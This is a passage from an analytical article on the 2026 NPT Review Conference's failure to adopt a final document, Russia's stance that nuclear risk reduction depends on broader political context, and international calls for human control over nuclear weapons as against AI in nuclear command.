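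On the last day, the United States proposed saving the paragraphs on the review process by adopting them as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, but Russia and China opposed it, and it failed. China did not want to pick parts out of a package.

Viet never put the document to the conference for adoption. An important reason was a line stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran and that Iran rejected it (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. Russia had blocked the previous one over Ukraine, but this time it said it deeply regretted that the draft had not come up for adoption. By June, Belousov was more relaxed, telling a Moscow seminar held by the PIR Center (2026),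 a Russian research group, "We do not view this as a tragedy," and adding that the treaty remained in force.

Agreement on the last draft would have changed little for human control, because the draft no longer contained the wording on it. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

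### Risk reduction only as part of something larger

Russia's other position at the conference makes it unlikely that anyone will clarify the statement soon. In his speech of 5 May, the second *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Belousov, 2026), Belousov said that no disarmament measure could be considered "separately from the general political-military and strategic context". He argued that the same was true of reducing nuclear risks, and that no model for doing so could be viable unless states first dealt with the "root causes" of their conflicts and respected one another's "core interests".

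The national report takes the same position. Strategic Simplicity says Russia believes risk reduction cannot produce results at present and will not pursue it within the group of five nuclear states. That group is the natural place to discuss what human control means, because its members could talk more frankly about command systems there than in front of 191 treaty parties.

Belousov's argument has some merit. Two governments arming opposite sides in a war can sign a risk reduction text and remain just as likely to fight, and the text may make them look more careful than they are. But precautions are most useful when relations are bad. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, although none of the root causes of the Cold War had been removed.

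Russia also accepts this in practice. In the same report, it lists measures it will maintain whatever the political climate, including missile launch notifications, communication lines and its promise not to aim missiles at other states. Sokov writes for the European Leadership Network that Moscow strongly favours direct links between governments and militaries but offers little beyond such established measures. The sentence on human judgment is a small exception to Belousov's rule, since Russia published it without waiting for the West to respect its core interests. This was easy because it required no talks and no change to any publicly known system.

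States without nuclear weapons have kept asking for further commitments. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons ended their first conference to review the treaty banning them. They called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons and warned against building AI into nuclear command, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*. All nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, boycotted the meeting.
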